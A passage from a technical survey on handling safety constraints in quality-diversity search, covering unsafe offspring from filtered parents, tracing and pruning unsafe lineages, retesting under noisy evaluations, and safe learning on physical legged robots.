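A filter can also produce mostly infeasible offspring even when all the parents are feasible. In the mutation-only runs on large maps, the filter ended with 31.8 playable maps in a population of 100. The chance of selection is proportional to novelty, and unplayable maps have a novelty of zero, so once a playable map exists, only playable maps become parents. Each generation keeps one map and replaces the other 99 with offspring. About 31 of those 99 were playable, so about two thirds of the offspring of playable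 parents were unplayable.

The earlier 2013 experiments, with 20 runs per setting, gave similar figures. The filter ended with 33.7 playable maps out of 100, and 185.5 out of 500 with a larger population.

Filtering out unsafe parents thus does not prevent unsafe offspring. With game maps, these offspring only waste computing time. If the solutions were gaits tested on a real robot, the robot could still run 68 unsafe trials in a generation of 100, even if the filter kept every unsafe gait from breeding.

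The share of offspring that are unsafe depends heavily on how the search makes offspring. With mutation only, about 45% of the filter's offspring were unplayable on medium maps and 23% on small ones. On large maps, with crossover and one playable map at the start, less than 5% were unplayable, because offspring that combine two playable maps tend to be playable.

Two-population methods run more unsafe trials than a filter. In the mutation-only runs on large maps, FINS ended with about 84 infeasible maps out of 100, compared with the filter's 68. With crossover and one playable map at the start, FINS ended with about 51 and the filter with about 4.5.

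Judging by the same numbers, infeasible parents seem to have contributed few playable maps late in the run. The offspring boost gave playable parents 50 offspring per generation. If 31% of those offspring were playable, as with the filter, playable parents would have supplied 15 or 16 playable maps, close to the 16.1 that FINS ended with. This estimate is rough because the two methods may have had different pass rates, but it fits the rest of the comparison, where infeasible parents mattered most for finding the first playable maps.

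### What happens to safe ancestry

FINS, FI2NS and FI-MAP-Elites deliberately use infeasible solutions as stepping stones to feasible ones. The infeasible population contributes only if some feasible solutions descend from it. When it does contribute, some of the feasible output therefore has unsafe ancestors, even if every feasible solution passes a perfect safety test.

Starting with safe solutions doesn't prevent this, because a safe parent can have an unsafe child, which can then have a safe child that migrates back. Suppose three of 50 feasible solutions have an unsafe parent in each generation, roughly the rate in the run that Kimbrough and colleagues traced. If these migrants breed as often as the others and each offspring has one parent, the share of feasible solutions with entirely safe ancestry after t generations is 0.94ᵗ, or about 5% after 50 generations and 0.2% after 100. The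 share falls faster with crossover, because an unsafe ancestor on either parent's side is enough.

None of this matters for game maps. A path-finding program can check every connection exactly, so a map that passes is playable even if its ancestors were not. Testing an unplayable map does no harm, and if one reached a player, the result would be a bad game.

Infeasible parents can be essential. Liapis and colleagues used FINS in Sentient Sketchbook, a design tool that suggests alternatives while a person is drawing a map. A half-finished sketch is often unplayable, but it is the right starting point because the designer wants something similar. The tool breeds from variations of the sketch and shows only playable suggestions. A strict filter would reject an unplayable sketch as a parent.

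The concrete roofs are a harder case. Simulating a poor design harms no one, and engineers can analyze the final design again before building it. Breeding from unsafe designs is acceptable if that second analysis is thorough enough to catch what the simulation missed. If it relies on the same simplified model, it will contain the same errors.

A short trial of a robot controller may miss a hazard, and the trial itself may cause damage. Liapis and colleagues suggest keeping walking controllers that fall over in a separate population and rewarding those that fall later or get back up. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean deliberately breeding from controllers known to fall.

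Breeding unsafe solutions for smaller violations creates a further risk, because their descendants can end up just inside the limit, where small test errors matter most. Suppose a gait's true final temperature is normally distributed around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A gait with an estimate of 85.5 °C passes the 86 °C limit but has a 40% chance of overheating. With an estimate of 80 °C, the chance is about 0.1%. A team could therefore set a lower limit for migrants than for the offspring of safe parents, though this would keep some useful gaits out of the feasible population for longer.

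A team that needs safe ancestry can still use a two-population search to find out what it would lose by using a filter. In a simulator, the team could run FI-MAP-Elites with a third archive that starts from safe seeds and accepts only safe offspring of its own members. If a cell has a safe gait in the ordinary feasible archive but is empty in the third, the search has so far reached that niche only through unsafe ancestors. If there are few such cells, the team would lose little by using a filter. If there are many, their gaits are good candidates for the tested seeds described in the previous section.

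## Can pruning undo an unsafe lineage that is discovered late?

Pruning can undo only part of the damage. If the team has recorded every solution's parents, it can find and delete an unsafe solution and all its descendants. Deleting them doesn't bring back the safe solutions they displaced, and with crossover the descendants may make up nearly the whole archive. No quality-diversity study appears to have pruned an unsafe lineage and measured the result. The closest evidence comes from work on noisy evaluations, in which researchers retest stored solutions for score and behaviour.

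### How unsafe solutions get in

Standard quality-diversity algorithms test each solution once. If results vary from one test to the next, the archive fills up with lucky solutions. *Extract-QD Framework* gives the example of a slow walking controller that looks like the fastest in its cell because of a sensor glitch. The slow controller replaces a better one, and then only an even luckier one can replace it. A glitch can also put a solution in the wrong cell. A four-legged gait recorded as three-legged may keep out every genuine three-legged gait, because none can match its speed.

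Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, measured how common such errors are. They added random noise to the scores and behaviours in three tasks, including walking with a simulated six-legged robot, then retested the contents of each cell 50 times. With plain MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the elites belonged in the cells they occupied.

A safety test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a search runs a million evaluations, 30% of the solutions are unsafe, and the test misses 1% of those, so 3,000 of the 300,000 unsafe solutions pass. If the test never rejects a safe solution, they make up about 0.4% of all passes. At that rate, an archive of 13,000 elites would contain about 55 of them. If each were fast enough to win a different cell, they could fill 3,000 cells, or 23% of the archive.

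Selection may push the share above 0.4%. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) notes that the fastest walking controllers can be more likely to fall, while others reliably reach 90% of the top speed. A search that ranks gaits by speed would therefore favour gaits that pass some short trials and fail others.

Flageat and Cully (2023) point out in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that MAP-Elites also tends to test many similar solutions, so there is a good chance that at least one gets a lucky result. If a safe gait near the temperature limit has 100 unsafe offspring, and the test has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

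### Errors that repeat every time

Some errors, such as a simulator's incorrect model of friction, are the same in every test. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), this gap at best makes the robot perform worse than expected, but it can also endanger the robot and the people around it.

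Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, measured this gap for solutions from quality-diversity search. They evolved robot-arm grasps for 32 everyday objects, then tested 7,183 of the grasps on three real robots. All had worked in simulation, but only 34% worked in reality. Some failed grasps relied on unrealistic friction or weight distribution. Others held part of a padlock that existed only in the computer model, or pushed the gripper inside the object.

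A search can also exploit errors in a learned model used in place of the real test. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to predict how well decks of cards would do. They expected MAP-Elites to find decks with overestimated performance, so after each search they played 200 simulated games with every elite and retrained the network on the results. A team that predicts motor temperatures could similarly test its elites on long walks and retrain its model, but the search would evaluate many gaits with the faulty model before each correction.

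### How much repeated tests help

Averaging N independent measurements divides the standard deviation of the error by √N. Suppose a gait's motor temperature settles at 90 °C, the limit is 86 °C, and each temperature estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The table shows the chance that the gait wrongly passes because the average of several estimates falls below the limit. In the last column, every estimate is also 5 °C too low, perhaps because the simulator overestimates how quickly the motors cool.

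| Estimates averaged | Random errors only | Random errors and a shared error of −5 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 69% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 84% |

Averaging 16 estimates almost eliminates wrong passes when the errors are only random, but with the shared error, more estimates make a wrong pass more likely because the average settles at 85 °C, just inside the limit.

The same is true of the 3,000 unsafe solutions that passed. If the test misses hazards independently each time, a second test leaves about 30 of them and a third will probably leave none. But suppose 2,400 of them have a hazard that the test can never detect, such as slow overheating in a five-second trial. Repeating the test then removes nearly all of the other 600 but never any of the 2,400.

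A second test is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. Huber and colleagues retested grasps in 100 variations of the simulator, with small random changes to the object's position, the robot's joints and the friction, and scored each grasp by the share of variations in which it worked. The score correlated only weakly with success on a real robot (average coefficient 0.27), but it still helped to choose grasps. On one robot arm, 44% of randomly chosen grasps worked, compared with 60% of the top-scoring ones. After a further search that optimized the score, 84% worked.

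*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) still lists training across many variations of a simulator among the most common ways to deal with the gap. But variation can't expose an error that every version shares. Varying friction, for example, won't reveal that a simulated padlock has a part the real one lacks. The grasps from Huber and colleagues' further search came close to working in every simulated variation, yet 16% of them failed on the real arm.

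Another approach is to put reliability before speed. The search in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) scores each controller on how well it should transfer to the real robot. A new controller that scores below a threshold has to beat the closest stored one on transfer, while one above the threshold competes on quality. This resembles the rule in section three that ranks feasible solutions first, and it depends just as heavily on the accuracy of the estimate.

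### When to retest

A team can retest solutions before or after they enter the archive. The timing affects how many offspring an unsafe solution that passed its first test by chance has before the team finds it.

The simplest method is to test every new solution several times, but this leaves fewer evaluations for new solutions. With 1,024 evaluations per generation and 32 tests per solution, the search can try only 32 new solutions instead of 1,024. Flageat and Cully (2023) found that this method also explored less. It ended with smaller archives for two of the simulated robots, and with 256 evaluations per generation it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that it rejects early controllers that don't yet walk reliably but could lead to ones that do.

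**Retesting the whole archive** did better on the hardest task, a simulated four-legged "ant". This method, called Archive-sampling, starts each generation by emptying the archive, retesting every solution and putting each back according to its updated average. Flageat and Cully concluded that adding varied solutions and retesting them later seems better than admitting only reliable ones.

The order of steps in Archive-sampling also happens to suit a safety check. A new solution enters the archive after one test, and the algorithm retests it in the next generation before choosing any parents. If the algorithm removed every solution that failed a retest, an unsafe one would have to pass twice before it could breed. If each test independently missed 1% of unsafe solutions, one in 10,000 would pass both. However, an archive of 13,000 gaits would need at least 13,000 retests per generation.

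**Retesting only part of the archive** takes fewer evaluations. Extract-ME, the algorithm introduced in *Extract-QD Framework*, uses 32 of every 128 evaluations to retest elites and the other 96 to test new offspring. It removes those elites from the archive before retesting them, and they then compete with the offspring for a place. Over ten runs per task, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method on every task and beat all of them on the ant task.

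With this split, there are three offspring for every retest. Elites average more than three offspring for each retest they receive, because only the top solution in each cell can breed, while some retests go to the reserves below it. So an unsafe elite that passed its first test by luck will typically have several offspring before its first retest. A team could prevent this by retesting new arrivals first and not letting them breed until they pass.

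Retesting only the solutions about to enter the archive would also add few trials. In Calamita and colleagues' three tasks, roughly 4–13% of offspring entered the archive, so one extra test for each would increase the number of trials by about the same percentage.

None of these retesting methods has been tested with a safety constraint, and they use averages, which can hide a failure. A gait that settles at 80 °C on nine walks and 95 °C on the tenth averages 81.5 °C, even though it overheated once. A safety check should use the worst result or count the failures. Extract-ME could do either because it already keeps every past result for each solution.

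However, deleting a solution after a single failure can discard safe solutions if the test sometimes raises false alarms. If the test wrongly fails a safe gait 1% of the time, 63% of safe elites will fail at least once in 100 retests. The team should therefore check any failure with a more reliable test before deleting the solution.

### Four responses to a late discovery

Suppose the overheating gait has been breeding for thousands of generations before a twenty-minute walk shows that it is unsafe. The team can delete only the gait, delete the gait and its descendants, retest the descendants, or bar the gait from breeding while keeping a record of its behaviour.

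| Response | Records needed | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the gait | Its place in the archive | All its descendants |
| Delete its descendants too | The parents of every solution ever stored | Only solutions that don't descend from it |
| Retest its descendants | The same, plus a test that can detect the hazard | Descendants that pass |
| Bar it as a parent | A separate record of its behaviour | All its descendants, and a memory of what it did |

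**Deleting only the flagged gait** requires no lineage records. It prevents further offspring from that gait but leaves existing ones in the archive, and some of these may have inherited the same hard push and can pass it on. This is enough only if none of the gait's offspring have entered the archive.

**Deleting the descendants too** is the only response that can restore safe ancestry. If the flagged gait was the only unsafe solution ever stored, the induction argument from section four applies again to the remaining solutions. But this can discard many safe solutions along with the unsafe ones. If an archive of 13,000 elites grew from 100 random solutions, each founder has an average of 130 descendants in the archive, all of which would be deleted if that founder were unsafe.

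The team needs a record of every solution that has ever been in the archive, because a chain of descent can pass through solutions that are no longer there. The record only needs to list each solution's identification number and those of its two parents. At four bytes per number, it would take only 12 megabytes even if all million solutions entered the archive. To find the descendants, the team marks the flagged gait, then goes through the list in order of birth and marks every solution with a marked parent. One pass is enough, because parents always come before their offspring.

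More detailed records can take a lot of memory. For their largest archives, Calamita and colleagues had to drop a measure of how varied each solution's ancestry was because it took too much memory. Storing each elite's full set of ancestors, with one bit for each of a million possible ancestors, would take about 1.6 gigabytes for 13,000 elites.

**Retesting the descendants** lets the team keep the safe ones. The test must be able to detect the hazard, as the long walk can, because the descendants have already passed the short trial. At 20 minutes each, testing 130 descendants takes about 43 hours, plus time for the motors to cool. If that is too long, the team should start with the flagged gait's children, which are the most likely to share the hazard.

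If a child of the flagged gait passes a reliable test, the team has much less reason to suspect that child's descendants, unless they also descend from the flagged gait by another route. Some of the children will no longer be in the archive, and the team needs their parameters to test them. At 36 four-byte numbers per gait, storing the parameters for a million gaits takes 144 megabytes. The neural network controllers for one walking robot in *Extract-QD Framework* have 5,702 parameters each, so storing a million of them would take about 23 gigabytes.

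Descendants that pass a retest still have an unsafe ancestor. I think this is acceptable for most teams if the retest is reliable, since their aim is usually to have safe gaits. A team that requires safe ancestry has to delete these descendants even though they passed.

**Barring the gait as a parent while keeping its behaviour** also leaves its descendants in place, but it keeps a record of what the gait did. As in section four, the record belongs in a second grid, so that the gait doesn't hold a cell that a slower safe gait could use. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) describes a separate map of 100 by 100 cells that can record every solution the search tries, whether or not it enters the archive, and uses this map to compare two versions of the search.

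A sensible way to combine these responses is to bar the gait immediately, suspend breeding from its descendants, retest them, and then delete those that fail. Without the suspension, the list of descendants would keep growing during the 43 hours of tests.

### Crossover makes almost everyone a relative

In standard MAP-Elites, each offspring has one parent. If 1% of the archive descends from a flagged gait, and those descendants reproduce and survive as well as other solutions, that share stays at about 1% on average. With crossover, a solution descends from the gait if either parent does, so the share nearly doubles each generation at first. The version of MAP-Elites in *Evolving Flying Machines in Minecraft Using Quality Diversity* (2023) sometimes picks two cells at random and applies crossover to their elites.

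If every offspring has two randomly chosen parents and each generation replaces the last, the share of solutions without the flagged ancestor after t generations is 0.99 raised to the power 2ᵗ:

| Generations | Share descended from the flagged gait |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% |

An unsafe lineage would spread more slowly in a real archive, which replaces its members more slowly, and mating between similar solutions would slow the spread further. But after a long run with crossover, deleting every descendant may still mean restarting the search.

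Most of these relatives will have inherited very little from the flagged gait. After ten generations, a solution has up to 1,024 ancestors in the starting generation, and only a few of them may come from the flagged gait's family. Benecke's gene-tracing method, described in section two, could show which relatives inherited the parameters that cause the hard push.

That only works if each parameter comes from one parent. Calamita and colleagues used a variation method that moves an offspring from its main parent directly towards or away from a second elite, so both parents can affect every parameter. Their measure of lineage depth follows only the main parent. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a safety team that kept only this record would miss every descendant that came through the second parent.

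### Emptied cells

Deleting an elite from MAP-Elites leaves an empty cell, which accepts the next solution that maps to it. Suppose the overheating gait, at 1.2 m/s, replaced a safe gait at 1.0 m/s. After the long walk, the team deletes the overheating gait, and the next arrival, a gait at 0.3 m/s, fills the empty cell. The team can't restore the safe gait because MAP-Elites discarded it when the faster gait replaced it.

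The search may find a similar gait again, but the overheating gait also kept out other safe gaits while it held the cell. The search discarded any safe gait slower than 1.2 m/s that landed there, and any offspring it might have had were lost too. These losses don't appear in family records, because a solution that never entered the archive has no descendants to trace.

The next gait to fill the cell may also overheat and still pass the five-second trial. Offspring often land near their parents, so if the team deletes only the flagged gait, its descendants in neighbouring cells could easily produce the replacement. The team should therefore introduce the better test before it empties the cell, or at least suspend breeding from the descendants.

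Several published algorithms keep reserves for cells that suddenly become empty, which can happen when an elite turns out to belong in a different cell:

- An algorithm from 2019 that retests elites when a new solution challenges them keeps ten solutions per cell, so that the next best can take over.
- Extract-ME keeps eight, and moves the others up when it takes out the top one for retesting.
- Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, keep a list of each cell's past elites. Their algorithm redraws the boundaries between cells as it runs, and when a cell's elite ends up outside it, the list supplies a replacement. They tested it on games such as Pong and cat-and-mouse.

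None of these experiments deleted solutions for being unsafe. If the overheating gait were deleted, a reserve chosen by score might not help much, because the next-fastest gaits in the cell could be its close relatives. In an archive with eight solutions per cell, all eight might have the same hard push.

A safety reserve should therefore include at least one solution from outside the top elite's family, preferably one that has passed the long walk. If the team had kept the 1.0 m/s gait in such a reserve, they could put it straight back into its cell.

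A simple alternative is to save a copy of the whole archive periodically. With 36 four-byte parameters per gait, a copy of 13,000 elites takes about 1.9 megabytes, so saving one every 10,000 evaluations would take less than 200 megabytes over a million evaluations. After deleting the unsafe lineage, the team can refill the empty cells from the last copy made before the flagged gait entered. That copy can't contain the flagged gait's descendants, but it may still contain other unsafe gaits, so the team should give the restored ones the long walk too.

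### Why replacing old solutions isn't enough

Some algorithms continually replace stored solutions, which may remove unsafe ones without deliberate pruning. In experiments with Deep-Grid, Flageat and Cully's 2020 algorithm, each cell held up to 50 solutions. Once a cell is full, each new arrival replaces one of them at random, regardless of score, so solutions that scored well by luck aren't protected indefinitely. About 80% of Deep-Grid's cells were correctly placed, compared with fewer than 20% for plain MAP-Elites.

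An unsafe solution in a full cell has a 36% chance of surviving 50 arrivals and a 1% chance of surviving 228, but replacing it doesn't remove its offspring. Flageat and Cully designed Deep-Grid so that high-scoring solutions with repeatable behaviour gradually fill their cells with near-copies. If the overheating gait is reliably fast and reliably lands in the same cell, the algorithm will multiply it. Random replacement removes lucky measurements, but it can't remove a consistent hazard that the search never measures.

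Calamita and colleagues' algorithm, which re-ranks the whole archive at every update, has the same limitation. It can drop a solution at any time, but based only on the solution's score and behaviour. Offspring of parents with deep lineages tend to last longer in the archive, so an old unsafe lineage may not die out by itself.

### Deleted behaviours become novel again

In novelty search, deleting an unsafe solution from the archive can send the search back to the same behaviour. Suppose behaviour is a single number, the archive contains solutions at 2, 5 and 8, and novelty is the mean distance to the two nearest neighbours. A new candidate at 5.2 is 0.2 from the solution at 5 and 2.8 from the one at 8, so its novelty is (0.2 + 2.8)/2 = 1.5.

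If the team deletes the solution at 5 because it is unsafe, the candidate's nearest neighbours become those at 8 and 2, at distances of 2.8 and 3.2. Its novelty doubles to 3.0, so with an admission threshold of 2 it would now enter the archive. The candidate may well be a near-copy of the deleted solution. If the short trial can't detect the hazard, the search could find, store and delete the same kind of solution repeatedly.

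*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) measured a similar effect when archives forget behaviours because of limited space. It ran novelty search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with archives limited to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 entries, and regularly recalculated the novelty of earlier populations against the current archive. Their novelty fell at first, as it should, but later rose again, in one case above its original value. Larger archives reduced the problem. The experiment had only three runs per setting and did not involve safety.

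Their alternative keeps a record of past behaviours without storing solutions. It uses two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to match the first network's output for every behaviour the search has found. The outputs nearly agree for familiar behaviours and differ for new ones, so the difference can serve as the novelty score. A team could delete an unsafe solution without erasing the network's record of its behaviour. On the same maze, old behaviours became novel again less often than with the limited archives, although the scores fluctuated during training.

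A simpler option is to keep the unsafe solution's behaviour in the novelty archive and delete everything else about it. The entry at 5 still keeps the candidate's novelty at 1.5, but the search can't breed from that entry. MAP-Elites can use a similar separation. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes a method that calculates novelty from one archive and stores elites in another. Removing an unsafe gait from the elites would leave the novelty record intact.

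Removing the record is sometimes better, because returning to an old region can be useful. Salehi and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a search often needs to revisit old regions, since reaching a new one may depend on a rare mutation from a familiar place. A team may also want a safe version of the behaviour at 5. If the team has a test that detects the hazard, and bars every solution that fails, a novelty of 3.0 rewards that safe version. If it has only the five-second trial, the same score rewards more gaits that overheat. The team should therefore keep the unsafe behaviour on record until the better test is in place, and only then decide whether to let the search return.

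## What do robots show when a trial itself can cause damage?

Penalties, filters and pruning all act after the trial (see section one), which is too late to protect a physical robot. Robot experiments suggest that a team can avoid many dangerous trials by limiting the robot's movements, predicting outcomes and giving the robot a way back to safety. None of the quality-diversity methods below has been shown to avoid every dangerous trial.

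It helps to separate three properties:

- A safe repertoire contains only safe solutions.
- A safe learning process does no harm while the robot builds the repertoire.
- A safe deployment does no harm when the robot later uses the repertoire, even on new ground or after damage.

A safe repertoire does not mean that the robot learned it safely or that its behaviors will stay safe if the robot is damaged. If a robot falls fifty times during learning and a filter discards every fall, the resulting repertoire is safe even though the learning process was unsafe. Learning in a simulator puts no hardware at risk, but a gait that was safe on the intact robot may be dangerous once a leg is missing.

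### How URSA learns on a real robot

URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), which Grillotti and colleagues published in August 2025, learns a repertoire directly on a four-legged Unitree A1. URSA uses both a filter and a safety term in the score.

A single neural network controls the robot. It receives the robot's current state and a target skill, and sets target positions for 12 joints 20 times a second. A skill is a short list of numbers describing average behaviour. If the numbers stand for foot contact, then 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 describes a gait that keeps the left feet on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, perhaps a limp. In the unsupervised version, a second network learns to compress the joint angles and torso height into two numbers, which serve as the behaviour descriptor, so nobody chooses what the numbers mean.

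URSA repeats these steps:

1. Choose a target skill close to one in the repertoire, and pursue it for 250 control steps, or 12.5 seconds.
2. Save every step in a dataset.
3. If the robot's state at a step is safe, add its two descriptor numbers to the repertoire.
4. In parallel, train a world model, which predicts what the robot will do next, and train the controller on imagined runs inside that model.

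The safe set is defined by hand. In the unsupervised experiment, a state is safe if its score for upright posture exceeds 0.7. The rule in the pseudocode is "Never add unsafe features to skill repertoire". The repertoire holds up to 4,096 entries, and once it is full, each addition removes the entry closest to its nearest neighbour. Reward does not affect which entries are kept, so a fast trot has no advantage over a slow shuffle if both are upright.

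The safety term acts on the controller. The cost of each step is 0.7 minus the upright score, and a network estimates C, the total future cost of pursuing a skill. Training tries to keep C at or below zero by maximizing

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · V − λ₁(1 − λ₂) · (D − δ) − λ₂ · C

where V is the expected future reward, D is the distance between the target skill and the robot's actual average behaviour, and δ is the distance allowed. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are learned and stay between 0 and 1. If λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 0.8, reward and skill-matching each get a weight of 0.1 and safety gets 0.8. If λ₂ reaches 1, only safety counts.

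In section three, a single weight tied to the archive's average violation could leave 130 overheating gaits uncorrected. URSA's weights are less prone to this because they depend on the state and the skill, so a skill that tips the robot over can have a high λ₂ while neighbouring skills have a low one.

However, a very upright step has a negative cost, so it can offset a fall. Nine steps with an upright score of 0.9 contribute −1.8, and one step with a score of 0 contributes 0.7. The total is −1.1, which satisfies the constraint if we ignore the slight discount on later steps. In a second experiment, where the robot had to match target speeds and turning rates, Grillotti and colleagues counted only shortfalls below 0.7, so upright steps could not offset a fall. That version suits a hazard where a single violation can break something.

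### What URSA's experiments measured

Grillotti and colleagues trained URSA on five hours of data from the real robot and, separately, on a million steps in simulation. They compared it with DayDreamer, which learned one way of walking, and DOMiNiC, which learned eight skills that each had to earn at least 90% of the best return. URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the baselines' skills did.

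The team then disabled single joints or whole legs. The robot had eight attempts to find a skill that still worked, using the trial-and-error method of Cully and colleagues. URSA beat both baselines in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones, although each real result comes from only two runs. When whole legs failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's few high-scoring skills were more useful than URSA's more varied ones.

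The paper doesn't report how many falls or unsafe states occurred during training or the damage tests. It therefore gives good evidence that the repertoire is varied and useful, but little evidence of how safe the learning was. People also had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

No ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) separates the effect of the filter from that of the safety term. The comparison with DayDreamer doesn't separate them either, because Grillotti and colleagues describe that baseline as URSA without the skill-matching constraint, which leaves the safety constraint in place. The reward also discourages falling, since it counts forward speed only while the upright score is above 0.7.

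A proper test would keep this reward fixed, switch the filter and the safety term on and off separately, measure the time spent outside the safe set, and count the stored skills that make the robot fall. I expect the safety term to affect mainly the number of falls, and the filter to affect mainly which skills the robot attempts.

The filter also checks single moments, while a skill describes average behaviour over time. A robot that is starting to fall still passes through states with an upright score above 0.7, and URSA can store any of them as a skill. In the speed-matching experiment, the robot followed extreme targets less accurately, probably because it could reach some of those speeds only briefly. A posture could also be impossible to sustain. URSA also picks targets near stored entries, so the robot may pursue a skill that never passed the filter.

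### One shared network instead of separate genomes

In MAP-Elites, each gait has its own parameters, or genome, so deleting a gait also deletes its parameters. URSA trains one network shared by all its skills, without parents or offspring, and each training update can change every skill.

URSA saves every step in the dataset before it checks safety, so falls also train the world model and, through it, the controller. Excluding an unsafe skill from the repertoire therefore doesn't erase what the network learned from it. Deleting that data could make things worse, because a model trained without falls may be poor at predicting them. The induction argument from section four doesn't apply here, since no skill has a separate line of ancestors to keep safe.

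Further training of a shared network can also make earlier test results out of date. A stored genome keeps producing the same motor commands, so a test of it remains valid while the robot and its surroundings stay the same. URSA's repertoire instead stores targets for the shared network to pursue. Even if a target produced a safe gait when tested, further training may change how the network pursues it. A team should therefore freeze the network before its final safety tests and repeat them after any further training.

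Grillotti and colleagues note that some of URSA's skills use similar gaits and rely on the same limbs, which leaves them vulnerable to the same damage. Skills could also share a hazard if, for example, several used the same hard push from the hind legs and all caused overheating. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) criticize existing methods for typically training one policy without modelling what its skills have in common or how they differ.

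Sharing parameters across skills helps when a team discovers a hazard late. If the motors overheat, for example, the team can add motor heat to the cost function and continue training, which may correct many skills at once. With separate genomes, the team would have to find and replace each overheating gait.

### Checking a gait before the robot tries it

In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) evolved separate controllers directly on a 3D-printed four-legged robot. They used Lim and colleagues' method from section one, which breeds candidates inside a learned model and runs only those the model predicts to be safe. Each controller had 24 parameters and ran for five seconds.

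Safety here meant staying within a small area. The robot explored within a circle of radius 0.5 m. If it strayed into the surrounding ring, which extended to 0.75 m, a recovery policy chose stored gaits to bring it back. If it went beyond the ring, the run ended. The team ran four versions of the algorithm, four times each, for up to two hours.

| Version | Predicts outcomes first | Has a recovery policy | Average number of trials |
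| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites | No | No | About 100 |
| Prediction only | Yes | No | About 100 |
| Recovery only | No | Yes | 1,400 |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 600 |

The robot soon left the ring without the recovery policy, and prediction delayed this only slightly. When the robot had the policy, adding prediction cut the number of trials by more than half, partly because training the model took time, and the archive was about as good. Fewer trials mean less wear, but in this experiment the recovery policy mattered much more than prediction.

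Every run also began with ten random controllers. A learned predictor can't protect these first trials because it has no data yet, and one run ended at this stage because the robot walked out of the ring. To reduce the risk, Smith and colleagues limited how far each joint could move, so that the legs wouldn't hit the body and the robot was less likely to flip over.

Lim and colleagues compared several levels of caution for the screening step. They rate each position by a number ε, which is 0 at the edge of the danger zone and 1 at the safest position visited so far. The most lenient rule requires only that the candidate's predicted end position has an ε above 0. A stricter rule requires the end position's ε to be above ε(1 − ε), calculated from the robot's current ε. A robot at 0.2 must therefore end above 0.16, so it can move only slightly closer to danger, while a robot at 0.9 may go down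 to just above 0.09.

A team could apply the same idea to heat. Nobody resets the robot between trials, so each motor starts as warm as the previous trial left it. The team could add motor temperature to the robot's state, treat temperatures above 80 °C as the recovery zone and make standing still the recovery behaviour. This would protect the motors during learning, but the overheating gait could still enter the archive because each five-second trial would end below the limit.

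In reinforcement learning, *Recovery RL* (2020) also uses a recovery policy, which it trains separately from the task policy. Before learning the task, it uses existing data to identify states from which a violation is likely. During task learning, it hands control to the recovery policy in those states. The robot doesn't have to wait for a violation, but someone has to supply data that show which states are dangerous.

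Another approach changes the penalty weights as the robot moves. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, suggest that learned multipliers, such as those in URSA, can react too slowly because they need many updates to rise from near zero. Their method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at every step. The weight on speed is

1 − [(roll / roll limit)² + (pitch / pitch limit)²]

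with a minimum of zero, where roll and pitch are cautious estimates of how far the body tilts sideways and lengthwise. If roll is halfway to its limit and pitch is zero, speed has a weight of 0.75. At the limit, only the penalty counts.

ROGER trained a 60-kg Unitree B1 from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without a fall. In simulation, it exceeded the tilt limit once in 50,000 steps. ROGER learns one gait rather than a repertoire, and on flat ground the gait had short steps and little foot lift. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong explain that longer steps are more likely to exceed this limit during random exploration. A quality-diversity search with such strict limits might leave the cells for long strides empty, even if a well-practised long stride would be safe.

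### Evolving in simulation, then choosing on the robot

An older approach builds the repertoire in a simulator, where falls are harmless, and leaves only a few trials for the real robot. Cully and colleagues tested it on a six-legged robot with one or two damaged or missing legs. The robot picked a promising gait from its repertoire of about 13,000, tried it and updated its predictions for similar gaits. It found a replacement gait in about a minute, after a median of eight trials. The replacements walked at 0.17–0.24 m/s, compared with 0.03–0.05 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot.

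However, the robot chose its trials for speed alone. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a gait that works well on an intact robot may behave very differently, and often harmfully, on a damaged one. They added a safety limit and tested the method on a simulated iCub, a fragile humanoid that costs about €250,000. The task was to crawl quickly without hitting the ground too hard.

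They first used MAP-Elites to build a map of about 1,500 ways of crawling. Four dimensions recorded how long each limb touched the ground, and a fifth recorded the total contact force. The map therefore kept gaits at many levels of force, including unsafe ones, to give a first estimate of where the safe region lay. In this it resembles Fioravanzo and Iacca's map in section three. Breeding from unsafe gaits did no harm in the simulator, but it meant the search could not guarantee that a safe gait had only safe ancestors.

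After damage, constrained Bayesian optimization chose each trial by maximizing

expected improvement × probability that the gait is safe

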